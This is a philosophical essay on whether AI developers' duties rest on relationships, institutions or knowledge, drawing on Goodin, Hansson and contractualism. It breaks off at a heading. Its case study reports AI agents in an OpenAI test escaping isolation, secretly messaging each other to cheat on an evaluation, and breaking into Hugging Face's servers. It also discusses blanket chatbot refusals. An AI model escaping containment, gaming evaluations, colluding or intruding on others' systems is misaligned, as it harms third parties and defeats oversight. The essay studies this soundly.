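# What grounds the duties of AI developers: relational, institutional and epistemic accounts

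## What does it mean for a developer's duty to have a ground?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators, researchers and often the companies themselves say that these firms have duties to the public, such as testing a model before releasing it or warning people about its dangers. They agree much less about where these duties come from. Some people trace them to a developer's relationship with those it could harm, others to laws and professional roles, and others to what the developer knows or could find out. The answer affects whom a company wrongs when it neglects a duty, and whether it would have had the duty without a statute.

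A duty is a requirement on someone's conduct that holds whether or not they want to comply. Its ground is the fact that makes it true that they have the duty. If Ana borrows fifty euros from Ben and promises to pay him back by Friday, her duty is to repay him by then, and its ground is her promise. Only Ana holds the duty, even if her brother is richer. Ben may press her for the money and a court may order her to pay, but a stranger who took the money from her purse and gave it to Ben would be stealing. We can therefore ask four questions about any duty (what it requires, what grounds it, who holds it and who may enforce it), and answering one rarely settles the others.

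Arguments about AI companies often confuse these questions. A spokesman who answers "you should have tested this" with "no law required it" has ruled out at most one possible ground. A critic who has shown that a company had a serious duty to test has not yet shown that a government may force it to, since people have many duties, such as keeping a promise to a friend, that no official may enforce. And "the industry must do better" does not specify who has the duty. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort the possible actors into AI systems, individual humans and institutions, and hold that only humans and institutions can have moral or legal duties. They argue that an AI system has no legal duties because no legal system counts it as a legal person, and no moral duties because it cannot choose to act differently. If they are right, any duty at issue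 when a model misbehaves belongs to the company and the people inside it.

### One duty, several grounds

Even if everyone agrees that a developer must test a model before release, the duty could rest on quite different facts, and what exactly it requires would depend on which facts ground it.

| Possible ground | To whom the developer owes the test | When the duty begins | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
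| The model puts other people at serious risk | Anyone it could harm, customer or not | When the developer's work first puts someone at risk, perhaps long before release | When more testing would cost more than the remaining risk justifies |
| Users rely on the model at the developer's invitation | Those users | When the developer invites them to rely on it | At the uses it invited |
| A statute requires testing | Whomever the statute protects or names, such as a regulator | When the statute takes effect and covers the model | At the statute's wording |
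| The developer promised to test | Whoever received the promise | When it made the promise | At what it promised, or earlier if the other party waives it |
| The developer has evidence of a danger | The people in danger | When the evidence reaches it, or when it should have looked | When reasonable inquiry has dealt with the worry |

During a trial run, a model might damage the records of a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer. The developer would have broken a duty to the hospital if the duty to test comes from the risk, but not if it comes from users' reliance. The ground also affects who can waive the duty. A government can release the company from a promise it received, but nobody can release the company on behalf of everyone at risk. Several of these grounds can hold at once, so a company that has tested enough to satisfy the statute may still have tested too little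 to meet its duty to the people in danger.

Ability does not belong in the left-hand column, because it is a condition for having a duty and does not explain why a developer has it. A developer who cannot detect a flaw has no duty to detect it, and Porter and colleagues therefore ask that any responsibility be practically achievable for whoever bears it.

The column on beneficiaries assumes that developers owe the duty to someone. Such duties are called directed, and breaching one wrongs the person or group to whom it is owed. Ben has a complaint against Ana that onlookers lack. The legal duty of care is also directed, since people owe it to those their actions affect. Other duties are not owed to anyone. Many people think that the owner of a great painting ought not to burn it, without thinking that burning it would wrong anyone in particular.

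Duties can also be divided by how people come to have them. People have natural duties to one another whatever they have agreed to and whatever institutions exist; the usual example is the duty not to injure a stranger. Special duties, such as a parent's duties to a child, hold only for some agents, because of a relation, role, promise or past action. A natural duty can also be a directed one, because injuring a stranger wrongs that stranger. Porter and colleagues place even the duty not to harm others under "role-responsibility", meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. That classification is useful to an engineer listing who must do what, but it obscures the duty's ground, since people owe this duty to strangers whether or not they hold a position.

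The word "responsible" can also cause confusion because it can refer to the future or the past. Forward-looking responsibility covers what someone must see to, as when a safety engineer is responsible for checking that a test environment is secure. Backward-looking responsibility covers what someone answers for after the event, and its weakest form is merely having caused something. For Porter and colleagues, an actor need only be one cause, not the main one, to be responsible in this weak sense. They distinguish it from legal liability and moral responsibility, which both require more.

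An example in Baum, Kiener and colleagues' *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) shows how far forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility can differ. The head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. Before it starts, she has to set the rules and limits under which it will work. If it then does damage, she has to answer to others for it. Baum and colleagues hold that she must do so regardless of fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. One can reject this strict view, but it is at least coherent, so "the company must answer for this" does not entail "the company breached a duty". Likewise, a company that proves it took every reasonable precaution may still owe the injured party an explanation.

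### Creating a duty and enforcing one

Institutions can create a duty where there was none. Nobody has a duty to drive on the left until their country settles on that side, and if the country changed sides, the duty would change too. Institutions can also specify or enforce a duty that already exists. Drivers ought not to endanger pedestrians, whether or not the law requires it. A speed limit makes that duty more precise, and the courts penalize drivers who break the limit. A driver who reasonably judged sixty to be safe may now have to do fifty, but the limit did not create the duty to take care.

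One way to tell the two jobs apart is to imagine that the institution no longer exists and ask whether the duty remains. If it does, it has a non-institutional ground, meaning one that would create the duty even if no law, role or agreement existed. This shows only that the other ground is sufficient by itself, not that the institution had no part in grounding the duty. For example, if a natural duty and a statute require the same conduct, people still have a duty after the statute is repealed, but the statute may still have bound them while it was in force.

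The EU's AI Act gives producers of high-risk AI systems a legal duty to carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks against the Act's requirements, before deployment. That duty could not have existed before the Act, but the accounts of ground differ on whether producers already owed the people at risk a careful check of some kind.

The same ambiguity runs through complaints about missing law. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, compared the company with a corner shop that must satisfy safety rules to sell a sandwich, while OpenAI faced "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* carried his remark alongside one from Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, who objected that reporting such incidents was still voluntary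 and wanted to make it mandatory. If a developer already owes the people it has exposed a prompt warning, a reporting law would add a deadline, an official recipient and a penalty. If it does not, the law would create the duty from nothing. Both men's words fit either reading. (Whether anyone may compel a developer to perform a duty that no institution created is a further question, and a yes about the duty does not bring a yes about compulsion.)

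### Three accounts of the ground

On the relational account, a developer's duties come from its relations to the people it affects. The relation might be vulnerability, which means being open to harm that another agent's acts or omissions can cause or prevent. It might also be the developer's power over people, or their reliance on it. These relations often occur together, but one can exist without the others. For example, a firm whose servers someone else's AI agent can reach is vulnerable to that agent's developer, even if it doesn't rely on the developer for anything. Duties grounded in these relations are normally directed, since the relation determines to whom the developer owes them.

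The institutional account traces developers' duties to laws, roles and recognised practices of accountability. An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a company is answerable if there is a record of who decided what, but accountable only if its explanation can lead to correction, repair or a sanction. On this account, we find out what a developer must do by looking at the rules that apply to it and the positions its people occupy.

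The epistemic account starts from what a developer knows or could find out. An epistemic duty is a duty about knowledge, such as a duty to investigate, to heed warnings or to disclose. Knowledge can be the ground of a duty, as when a walker who discovers that a bridge has collapsed must warn the drivers heading for it. It can also be what a duty requires, as when a bridge's builder must inspect it. The ground of the builder's duty may be something other than knowledge, such as the danger to those who cross or the terms of the contract. A developer that failed to look into a warning might have breached either kind of duty.

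### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were meant to stay inside an isolated environment but got out onto the internet. In July they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Most of this was done by a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty that begins only at release would not have applied to it.

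No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the September brief of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a forty-expert body set up by the UN General Assembly. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on an evaluation. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks, and many agents looked for solutions elsewhere. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with staff from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, calls the attack an offshoot of this joint cheating and says 700 agents took part.

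The damage disclosed so far was limited. Hugging Face first reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and Scientific American noted in July that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. In August, OpenAI described somewhat broader access, reporting that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They also entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform.

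According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. A lack of malice bears on blame, but it leaves open whether OpenAI had taken the care it owed.

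In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for its brief, the UN panel offers two explanations of what went wrong. The default explanation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's list of simultaneous failures, from network isolation to monitoring and response. The more serious explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. The difference affects what a duty of care would have required. A company can be held to security engineers' established standards for isolating a network, but there is no comparable standard yet for training out unwanted goals.

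It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations, but the leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message exchange or understand what it meant. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on the UN brief, write that engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a July audit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* quotes OpenAI's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

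The outside investigators can check little of this. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the terms of their work. Greenblatt gives the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists 26 June to 13 July, and neither period includes May. The UN panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's findings and wider research. So the evidence about May comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company's admission that its staff saw something goes against its own interest, which is a good reason to believe it. Its claim that nobody in charge understood what the staff had seen deserves less confidence, because that is more comfortable for the company to report.

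## What do developers owe to everyone they put at risk?

Someone who injures a stranger cannot excuse himself by saying he never promised not to. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, explains why by distinguishing natural duties from what he calls obligations, which are one kind of special duty. We take on obligations through voluntary acts, such as making a promise, holding public office or accepting the benefits of a fair arrangement. An institution or practice defines what they require, and we normally owe them to definite people. Natural duties apply without any such act, and we owe them to people generally. Besides the duty not to injure others, Rawls lists a duty to help someone in danger when doing so requires little sacrifice. He finds it plausible that duties not to harm weigh more than duties to do good, at least where we can tell the two apart.

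If developers have this duty, they had it before any law required it, and they owe it to people who have never heard of them. They also cannot easily excuse harm to some people by pointing to the good they do for others. But Rawls's list concerns harm, and developers mostly expose strangers to the risk of harm rather than to harm itself.

### Why risk is harder than harm

Developers' duties have to cover the risks they impose as well as the outcomes, even though many risks come to nothing. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who does not reinforce a bridge before a very heavy transport crosses it, although it has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. The bridge holds. If only the outcome counted, she would have acted rightly, which hardly anyone would accept. She also could not have used that standard to decide, because she learned the outcome too late.

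*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines the objection that a right against risk would rule out all ordinary activities. For example, if I may do nothing that raises the chance that I kill you, I may not drive in your town. One reply is to ignore risks below some threshold. Hansson cites Robert Nozick's doubt that people who think stealing even a penny violates someone's rights have a principled way of saying which probabilities are too small to matter. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, replies differently, by rethinking the concept of risk rather than the concept of a right.

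Professional risk analysts multiply the probability of each harm by its severity, add up the results for everyone affected, and accept the risk if the total benefit is greater. Hansson tests this method with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman has a 90 per cent chance of dying if he goes in. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. That makes ten expected deaths against 0.9, so by this method he should go in. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, to avoid treating one man unfairly. The method also ignores who benefits. A polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear all the health risk and get little of the money.

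### A right with exceptions

Hansson starts instead from a right that others not expose us to risk, and asks what can override it. A benefit to somebody else is not enough. Requiring that each risk benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since other people's driving endangers me without benefiting me. He therefore lets people exchange risks. Other drivers may endanger me because I may endanger them, and a factory whose product I never use may endanger me if the factory that makes the product I do use endangers someone else. Such a system could still leave all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that is barely better off than it would be outside society. So his final rule allows others to put a person at risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which she benefits.

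A developer must therefore give reasons for exposing each particular person to risk, and a large total benefit may not be reason enough. Hansson adds that overriding a person's right not to be put at risk does not cancel it, so the person may still be owed something, perhaps an explanation or payment.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and its biggest gap is that it does not specify what counts as the system. A developer will want to count all of AI, including the medicines it may help discover, while a hospital whose records were endangered by a test may want to count only that test. Counting only the test is fairer when the developer could have removed the risk and kept the benefit, because the medicines then did not depend on endangering the hospital.

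It is also hard to say what is bad about a risk that never leads to harm. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek answers that it reduces a person's autonomy. She needs enough safe options to plan her own life, and imposing a risk on her takes some away, much like laying traps where she might walk, even if she never steps on one. A 2013 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, objected that a risk "limits" her options only metaphorically. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* raises a related objection. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use, and a path that looks dangerous on that evidence may in fact be safe, whereas a trap actually closes the path.

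These objections count against calling every risk a harm, but the duty does not depend on that claim. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone still could not have justified the drive to the other people on the road. According to Jotwell's review of his 2017 book, Oberdiek holds that we must describe the risks we impose in a way we could justify to others. A company might describe the same test as "an evaluation in an isolated environment" or as "letting agents with reduced safeguards look for a way out". The second description suggests a much higher chance of harm, and the company may not choose the first merely because it sounds better.

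### Before or after the outcome

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, centres on justification to each person. On his view, an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that contractualists usually compare people's complaints one by one, without adding them up. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. He should be rescued even if millions are watching, because each viewer's complaint is weaker than his.

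Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint someone has when they face only a risk of harm. On the *ex ante* view, we judge the complaint before the outcome and discount it by how unlikely the harm is. On the *ex post* view, we look ahead to the outcome and count the complaint of whoever is harmed at full strength.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses a case by Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so we expect about a thousand deaths. The *ex post* view favours the first vaccine, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick, who defends the *ex ante* view, prefers the second, because we would choose it for the sake of a single child and the same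 reasoning applies to each of the million. Scanlon used to reason *ex post*, but Rüger notes that he has changed his position and credits Frick's work.

Rüger replies that the *ex ante* view makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at one box of ordinary glass and kill Zeta, who is inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose heavier glass will stop the bullets, though the hostages inside will be disfigured. Contractualists would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it, and on Rüger's figures for well-being, each has better prospects if the villain shoots at that box. The *ex ante* view then permits him to shoot at it, even though this would still kill the person inside.

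Steuwer takes a position in between. If facts already settle who will die, that person has a full complaint even though nobody can name her, but if who will die is still a matter of chance, everyone has only a discounted complaint. With many software risks, the facts already settle who will be harmed. If an agent can break into only those servers that run a certain outdated program, the owners of those servers are already the ones in danger, whether or not the developer knows who they are. Rüger's and Steuwer's arguments both count against a developer who says that the risk to any particular company was tiny.

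### One in a million, for 100 million people

Suppose a product gives each of 100 million people an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 100. The actual number will very probably be between 80 and 120, and there is practically no chance that everyone survives. Now suppose a different product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 100 million together. Each person faces the same risk and the expected number of deaths is still 100, but almost certainly nobody will die.

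A cost-benefit analyst who counts expected deaths treats the two products alike. Hansson points out that the usual argument for counting this way assumes luck evens out over many cases. That holds for a seat belt law, which saves a fairly predictable number of lives each year, but not for a nuclear war or any other disaster too large for better luck elsewhere to offset.

*Ex ante* contractualists also treat the products alike, because each person has the same slight complaint against both. *Ex post* contractualists, surprisingly, find the product that could kill everyone easier to justify. If the risks are independent, someone will almost certainly die, and that person, whoever it turns out to be, has a complaint of nearly full strength. If everyone shares one fate, even the worst-off person has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so the strongest complaint is a millionth as strong.

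Steuwer constructs the same contrast with 40 million Californians and uses it to argue against the *ex post* view. Defenders of that view want to treat equal numbers of expected deaths equally. To do so here, they would have to add up millions of tiny complaints, and it is then hard to see why they should not also add up the football viewers' complaints.

Most people would probably fear the shared disaster more. One explanation is risk aversion. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Although both are worth 4.5 on average, nearly everyone would see a difference between them. But risk aversion doesn't explain why anyone should fear the shared disaster more for her own sake, since her own chance of dying is the same whether or not the disaster is shared.

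The two cases differ only in what happens to everyone else. After 100 scattered deaths, relatives can still raise the children, hospitals can still treat the sick and the country can still function. After 100 million deaths at once, much of that is gone. The duty to each individual therefore requires the same care in both cases. A developer has a further reason to avoid the shared disaster, but it owes this extra care to a community, or to nobody in particular, and the natural duty not to endanger individuals does not account for it. The developer must also justify its policy as a whole. A company that takes a one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster with each of a thousand releases takes roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance overall.

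### People who were never asked

Consent can justify a risk that would otherwise wrong someone, as when a patient agrees to surgery. But a developer cannot get the actual consent of everyone its models might affect. Hansson notes that if we needed such consent for every risk, each of us could veto other people's driving and heating, and nothing would get done. Users who accept a developer's terms may consent to some risks to themselves, but they cannot consent on behalf of others, such as a hospital that never dealt with the developer.

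The developer might argue that people would have agreed to the risk under fair conditions. Rawls derives the natural duties from a hypothetical agreement of this kind. Hansson objects that people with different attitudes to risk would agree to different rules, and that the debate after Rawls's book produced no single rule they would all accept. The developer's claim that people would have agreed may therefore reflect only how much risk the developer itself finds acceptable.

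A more modest standard, between a veto and an imagined agreement, is to consider whether people accept a risk and how far they can influence it. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) consider both in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, which applies Hansson's approach to health care. A developer could partly meet this standard by describing its tests in advance and letting outsiders object or protect themselves.

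A benefit to the exposed person can partly replace consent, but a payment after the harm is a weaker substitute. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) discusses the common view that we may run socially useful risks only if we compensate the victims. *Ex ante* contractualists have trouble explaining why victims have a claim to compensation. If the risk was justifiable to everyone beforehand, it is unclear what complaint the victims still have. Money can pay for rebuilding a server, but it cannot make up for a death, and after the shared disaster nobody would be left to receive it.

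### Did OpenAI breach this duty?

Hugging Face had not agreed to anything, and OpenAI's lack of intent is not a complete defence. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that developers are responsible for any use of their systems that they could reasonably have foreseen, unless they have taken steps against it. They imagine a machine that kills a random person if someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who triggered it without ever having heard of it would not be to blame, but someone who throws a rock at a person's head is still to blame if they refuse to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks are writing about civilian AI in armed conflict, but their reasoning also applies to a test that goes out of control. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, so it had evidently considered that they might otherwise reach other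 people's systems.

The test itself may well have been justifiable, since companies like Hugging Face benefit when developers learn how dangerous their models are. But if the UN panel's default explanation is right and OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, OpenAI exposed Hugging Face to a risk it could have removed while still learning what it wanted to know. OpenAI could hardly have justified that to Hugging Face, so it probably breached its natural duty. It would have breached that duty even if the agents had never found Hugging Face, and the limited damage mainly affects how much compensation it owes. If the agents instead got out because of goals that no known precaution could have contained, the question is whether OpenAI should have run the test at all, which is harder to answer.

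None of this depends on OpenAI being an AI company. The owner of a chemical plant with a faulty valve would breach the same duty to the plant's neighbours, and negligence law also requires people in every trade to take reasonable care. The duty requires more precautions from a developer than from the plant's owner only if the developer's models put people at greater risk. Many people think that frontier developers also owe the public more than we ask of everyone who creates a risk, such as special concern for those who depend on them. The natural duty supports such demands only where meeting them would reduce unjustified risk.

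## Does other people's vulnerability create special duties?

Parents must look after their own children before other people's, and doctors owe their patients more than they owe passers-by. The usual explanation for such special duties is that people take them on voluntarily. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), argued that they come instead from other people's vulnerability to us, whether or not we agreed to them. If he is right, frontier developers could owe the people their models affect more than the care everyone owes strangers.

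### Goodin's argument

According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a post on the philosophy blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, Goodin understands vulnerability as a relation in which a person is always vulnerable to a particular agent with respect to a particular threat. A tenant whose boiler breaks in January is vulnerable to her landlord, because he can have it repaired. If she lives from payday to payday, she is also vulnerable to her employer. The harm can come from what the agent does or fails to do, but the agent must have some choice in the matter.

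Much of his case rests on comparing vulnerability with consent as explanations of the special duties we already recognise. Parents are his clearest example. *Parental Responsibility*, from the same blog, reports that he accepts that society decides who must raise a child and usually picks the biological parents. But in his view someone must do it because the child is helpless, so even a father who never wanted a child must make sure it is fed.

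Professionals are a harder case, since doctors and lawyers do agree to serve their clients. *Professional Responsibilities* lists three features of their work that Goodin thinks a mere contract would not explain. The terms are largely standard, so the parties can negotiate very little. Professionals may choose their clients but must respond in an emergency. A therapist who wants to stop treating a patient must give the patient notice and time to find someone else. These rules make sense if they exist to protect a person who needs help, knows less than the professional and cannot easily go elsewhere.

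Promises seem to be the best evidence that special duties come from consent. *Promises and Contracts* sets out Goodin's alternative view, that a promise binds us because the other person makes plans that rely on it and so becomes vulnerable to us. If Ana promises to repay Ben by Friday, for example, he may count on the money for his rent. But Ana still ought to pay even if Ben is rich, never expected to see the money again and has made no plans for it. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* concludes that Goodin is right to deny that all special duties are voluntary but may overstate his case, since consent and reciprocity also help explain many of them.

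In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, Goodin (1985) points out that far more people are vulnerable to us than we have made commitments to. If vulnerability explains our special duties to family and clients, we must have similar duties to all these other people. In *Defending the Welfare State*, an exchange between Obler and Goodin (1986), Obler disputed that duties to needy strangers have the same source as duties to family. There is some reason to side with Obler, since a mother's duties may come partly from the life she shares with her child. If so, a stranger who was equally vulnerable to her would have a weaker claim.

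On Goodin's account, the duty falls on whoever can most affect the interest at stake. As Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) put it in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, the more Sally can affect Mary's interests, the greater Sally's responsibility to protect them. If a passenger stops breathing during a flight, a doctor on board has a stronger duty to resuscitate him than a philosopher who never learned how, even though the doctor did not agree to this duty when she bought her ticket.

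Sometimes only a group can protect someone. Six passers-by may be able to lift a car off a cyclist when none of them could do it alone. Goodin therefore holds that we have duties to people who are vulnerable to us collectively as well as individually, and he defends the welfare state as one way for citizens to fulfil their collective duties. The same reasoning could apply to frontier developers. If competition leads all of them to cut their testing short, the public is vulnerable to what they do together. A company would need to do more than match its rivals' testing, because it could also help arrange for all of them to test more.

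Goodin wants the strong to treat the weak well, but he also wants to make some kinds of dependence less dangerous. He argues that exploitation is easiest when one person has discretion over something that another needs and cannot get elsewhere. He thinks the welfare state can make dependence morally acceptable in a way that individual help cannot. For example, a person with a legal right to a pension does not have to please a rich neighbour. For a developer, this might mean letting users take their records to a competitor, or giving other companies a simple way to block its agents.

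### Care ethics and three kinds of vulnerability

Care ethics, a tradition within feminist philosophy, also rejects the idea that duties begin with agreements between independent adults. Eva Kittay stresses that everyone has depended, or will depend, on someone else's sustained labour. Virginia Held objects that the dominant moral theories describe free and equal people choosing their relations, when many relations, such as a child's to its parents, are unequal and unchosen. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) draw on Held and Joan Tronto for the claim that we have some duties simply because we can harm others and know that we can.

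Goodin's principle requires people to prevent harm, but care ethics, as *Parental Responsibility* points out, also requires them to benefit those in their care. A teacher who kept her pupils safe all year but taught them nothing would have protected them without caring for them well. Most frontier developers have no caring relationship with the public at large, so this extra requirement applies mainly to products that people use as companions or advisers.

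Rogers and colleagues distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, because we have bodies, fall ill and need one another. A man who describes his chest pain to a chatbot is vulnerable in this way, and a soothing answer may delay his call for an ambulance. Situational vulnerability is caused or worsened by a person's circumstances. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a family whose house has flooded. A family with insurance in a rich country will soon recover, but a family with neither advantage may never recover. A widow who starts confiding in a chatbot after her husband's funeral is situationally vulnerable.

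Pathogenic vulnerability arises from abusive or unjust relations, or from attempts to help that make matters worse. For example, a company may sell a companion chatbot as a remedy for loneliness, and its users may then neglect friends who would have made them less lonely. A safety test can also create this kind of vulnerability by exposing outsiders to the danger it was designed to measure. The distinction matters because developers can try not to add to the harm caused by illness or grief, even though they cannot abolish either.

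### How the idea has reached AI

In 2024 the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant coined the term "vulnerability gap" for an imbalance between the people AI affects and the people who make it. *The Vulnerability Gap*, Technomoral Futures' description of a doctoral project they supervise, explains that the people affected become increasingly exposed to harm, while the makers seldom have to face those they have harmed. Two colleagues are usually vulnerable to each other. If I hurt you, you can confront me, and I may feel ashamed and learn from it. The project assumes that AI systems, which are not sentient, cannot take part in such an exchange, and the people behind them are often numerous and hard to reach.

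Philosophers had already described a "responsibility gap", in which nobody knows enough about a system, or controls it well enough, to be responsible for what it does. A vulnerability gap can exist even if a company knows and controls a great deal. When Hugging Face reported the break-in, for instance, its staff did not yet know whom to confront. The vulnerability gap makes people more vulnerable in Goodin's sense, because if they cannot reach the developers who endanger them, they depend more on those developers' willingness to take care. The gap does not itself explain why developers have duties.

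Xu and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots that speak warmly, remember personal details and keep up what feels like a relationship. They reject two common policies. One restricts everybody, for instance by having the chatbot refuse all requests that touch on self-harm. The other applies stricter rules to listed groups, such as minors and older adults. Under the second policy, several rules might apply to one person and conflict, as in Xu and colleagues' example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. The lists would also miss a healthy man of forty whose marriage ended last week.

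They propose that a chatbot respond to what they call a vulnerability situation, which combines the user's condition, the topic, the pattern forming across conversations and the design of the product. The harm may be to the user's body, emotions, beliefs, decisions or relationships, and often to several at once. If a user asks a chatbot to confirm that his neighbours are plotting against him, it should acknowledge his fear without agreeing that the plot exists. It does not have to decide whether he is ill, and should not keep a lasting record that he is a vulnerable person. Age still matters with children, though, because thousands of ordinary conversations may teach a child what to expect from a relationship, even if none of them contains a warning sign.

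Xu and colleagues offer this as an ethical proposal and concede that current systems cannot reliably do everything it requires. They also write as if the system had obligations to its users. If AI systems cannot have duties, as Porter and colleagues argue, these must be the company's duties. So a company that cannot yet build a chatbot that notices such situations may have to avoid selling one that invites people to become attached to it.

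### Does the duty ever stop?

Any driver could run me over and any cook could poison me. If vulnerability creates duties, everyone seems to have them towards everyone else, and vulnerability no longer helps us decide whom to protect first. Fineman (2024), in *Understanding the Duty to Care*, accepts that we are all vulnerable and concludes that we should study institutions instead of individuals. That may be good advice for designing a health service, but it does not settle what a company owes a particular hospital.

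Goodin replies that his principle is above all an argument for helping people in dire need. A narrower definition of vulnerability would also help, and the ethicists Schroeder and Gefenas argue that it should include both an external danger and an inability to protect oneself. *The Vulnerability Principle* reserves the term "special vulnerability" for people under actual threat. A child struggling in a lake has a claim on everyone nearby that a child walking along the shore does not. If we also ask who is able to help, we get a workable order of priority.

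We still do not know how much anyone must do. Because Goodin's principle covers omissions, a developer whose model can find flaws in software would have some duty to every hospital whose systems it could make safer. Perhaps it should help a few of them. But hardly anyone would say that declining to look for flaws wrongs a hospital as much as letting an agent loose on its servers. Both hospitals are vulnerable to the developer, so the difference must come from something other than vulnerability.

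### Which interests count?

A shopkeeper is vulnerable to the rival who opens across the street, and a burglar is vulnerable to the neighbour who may call the police, but neither the rival nor the neighbour has a duty to protect them. Some vulnerability is worth having. Formosa, in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, notes that a game is only interesting if you can lose, and that you could avoid disloyal friends by having no friends. To tell which vulnerabilities matter, we need a view about what deserves protection. Formosa, following Kant, would protect people's capacity for rational agency, while Rogers and colleagues give priority to vital needs, which must be met to avoid serious harm.

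Goodin can reply that he leaves the meaning of "interests" open, so his principle can accommodate either view. But he would then concede that vulnerability is only part of the ground, though it may be a necessary part. A hospital's need to keep its patients' records safe explains why someone ought to protect them, and the developer's control over an agent with access to them explains why that duty falls on the developer. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* suggests a similar division, in which one principle determines what a duty requires and another determines who has to act.

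### When people don't want protection

People who decide that others are vulnerable may stop listening to them. Rules that protect people who may be unable to consent can keep children, pregnant women and older people out of medical trials, and doctors then know less about how to treat them. Rogers and colleagues think Goodin's principle makes this kind of mistake more likely because it is meant to protect people but not to help them act for themselves.

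An AI company can make the same mistake by having its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with anyone. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. Refusing would take this help away, and some users would move to models with fewer safeguards.

Rogers and colleagues answer that we should protect people in ways that restore their control over their own lives, and involve them in the decisions wherever possible. They rely on relational theories of autonomy, which hold that people need a great deal of support from others to learn to run their own lives and to keep doing so. If so, a person can be both dependent and autonomous. Xu and colleagues apply much the same idea when they ask that users be able to dispute a chatbot's assessment of them. Protection and autonomy can still conflict in an emergency, and someone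 must then judge which matters more. The conflict hardly arises with bystanders, because a developer that keeps its agents out of a hospital's servers, for example, isn't overriding the hospital's wishes.

### The concept in court

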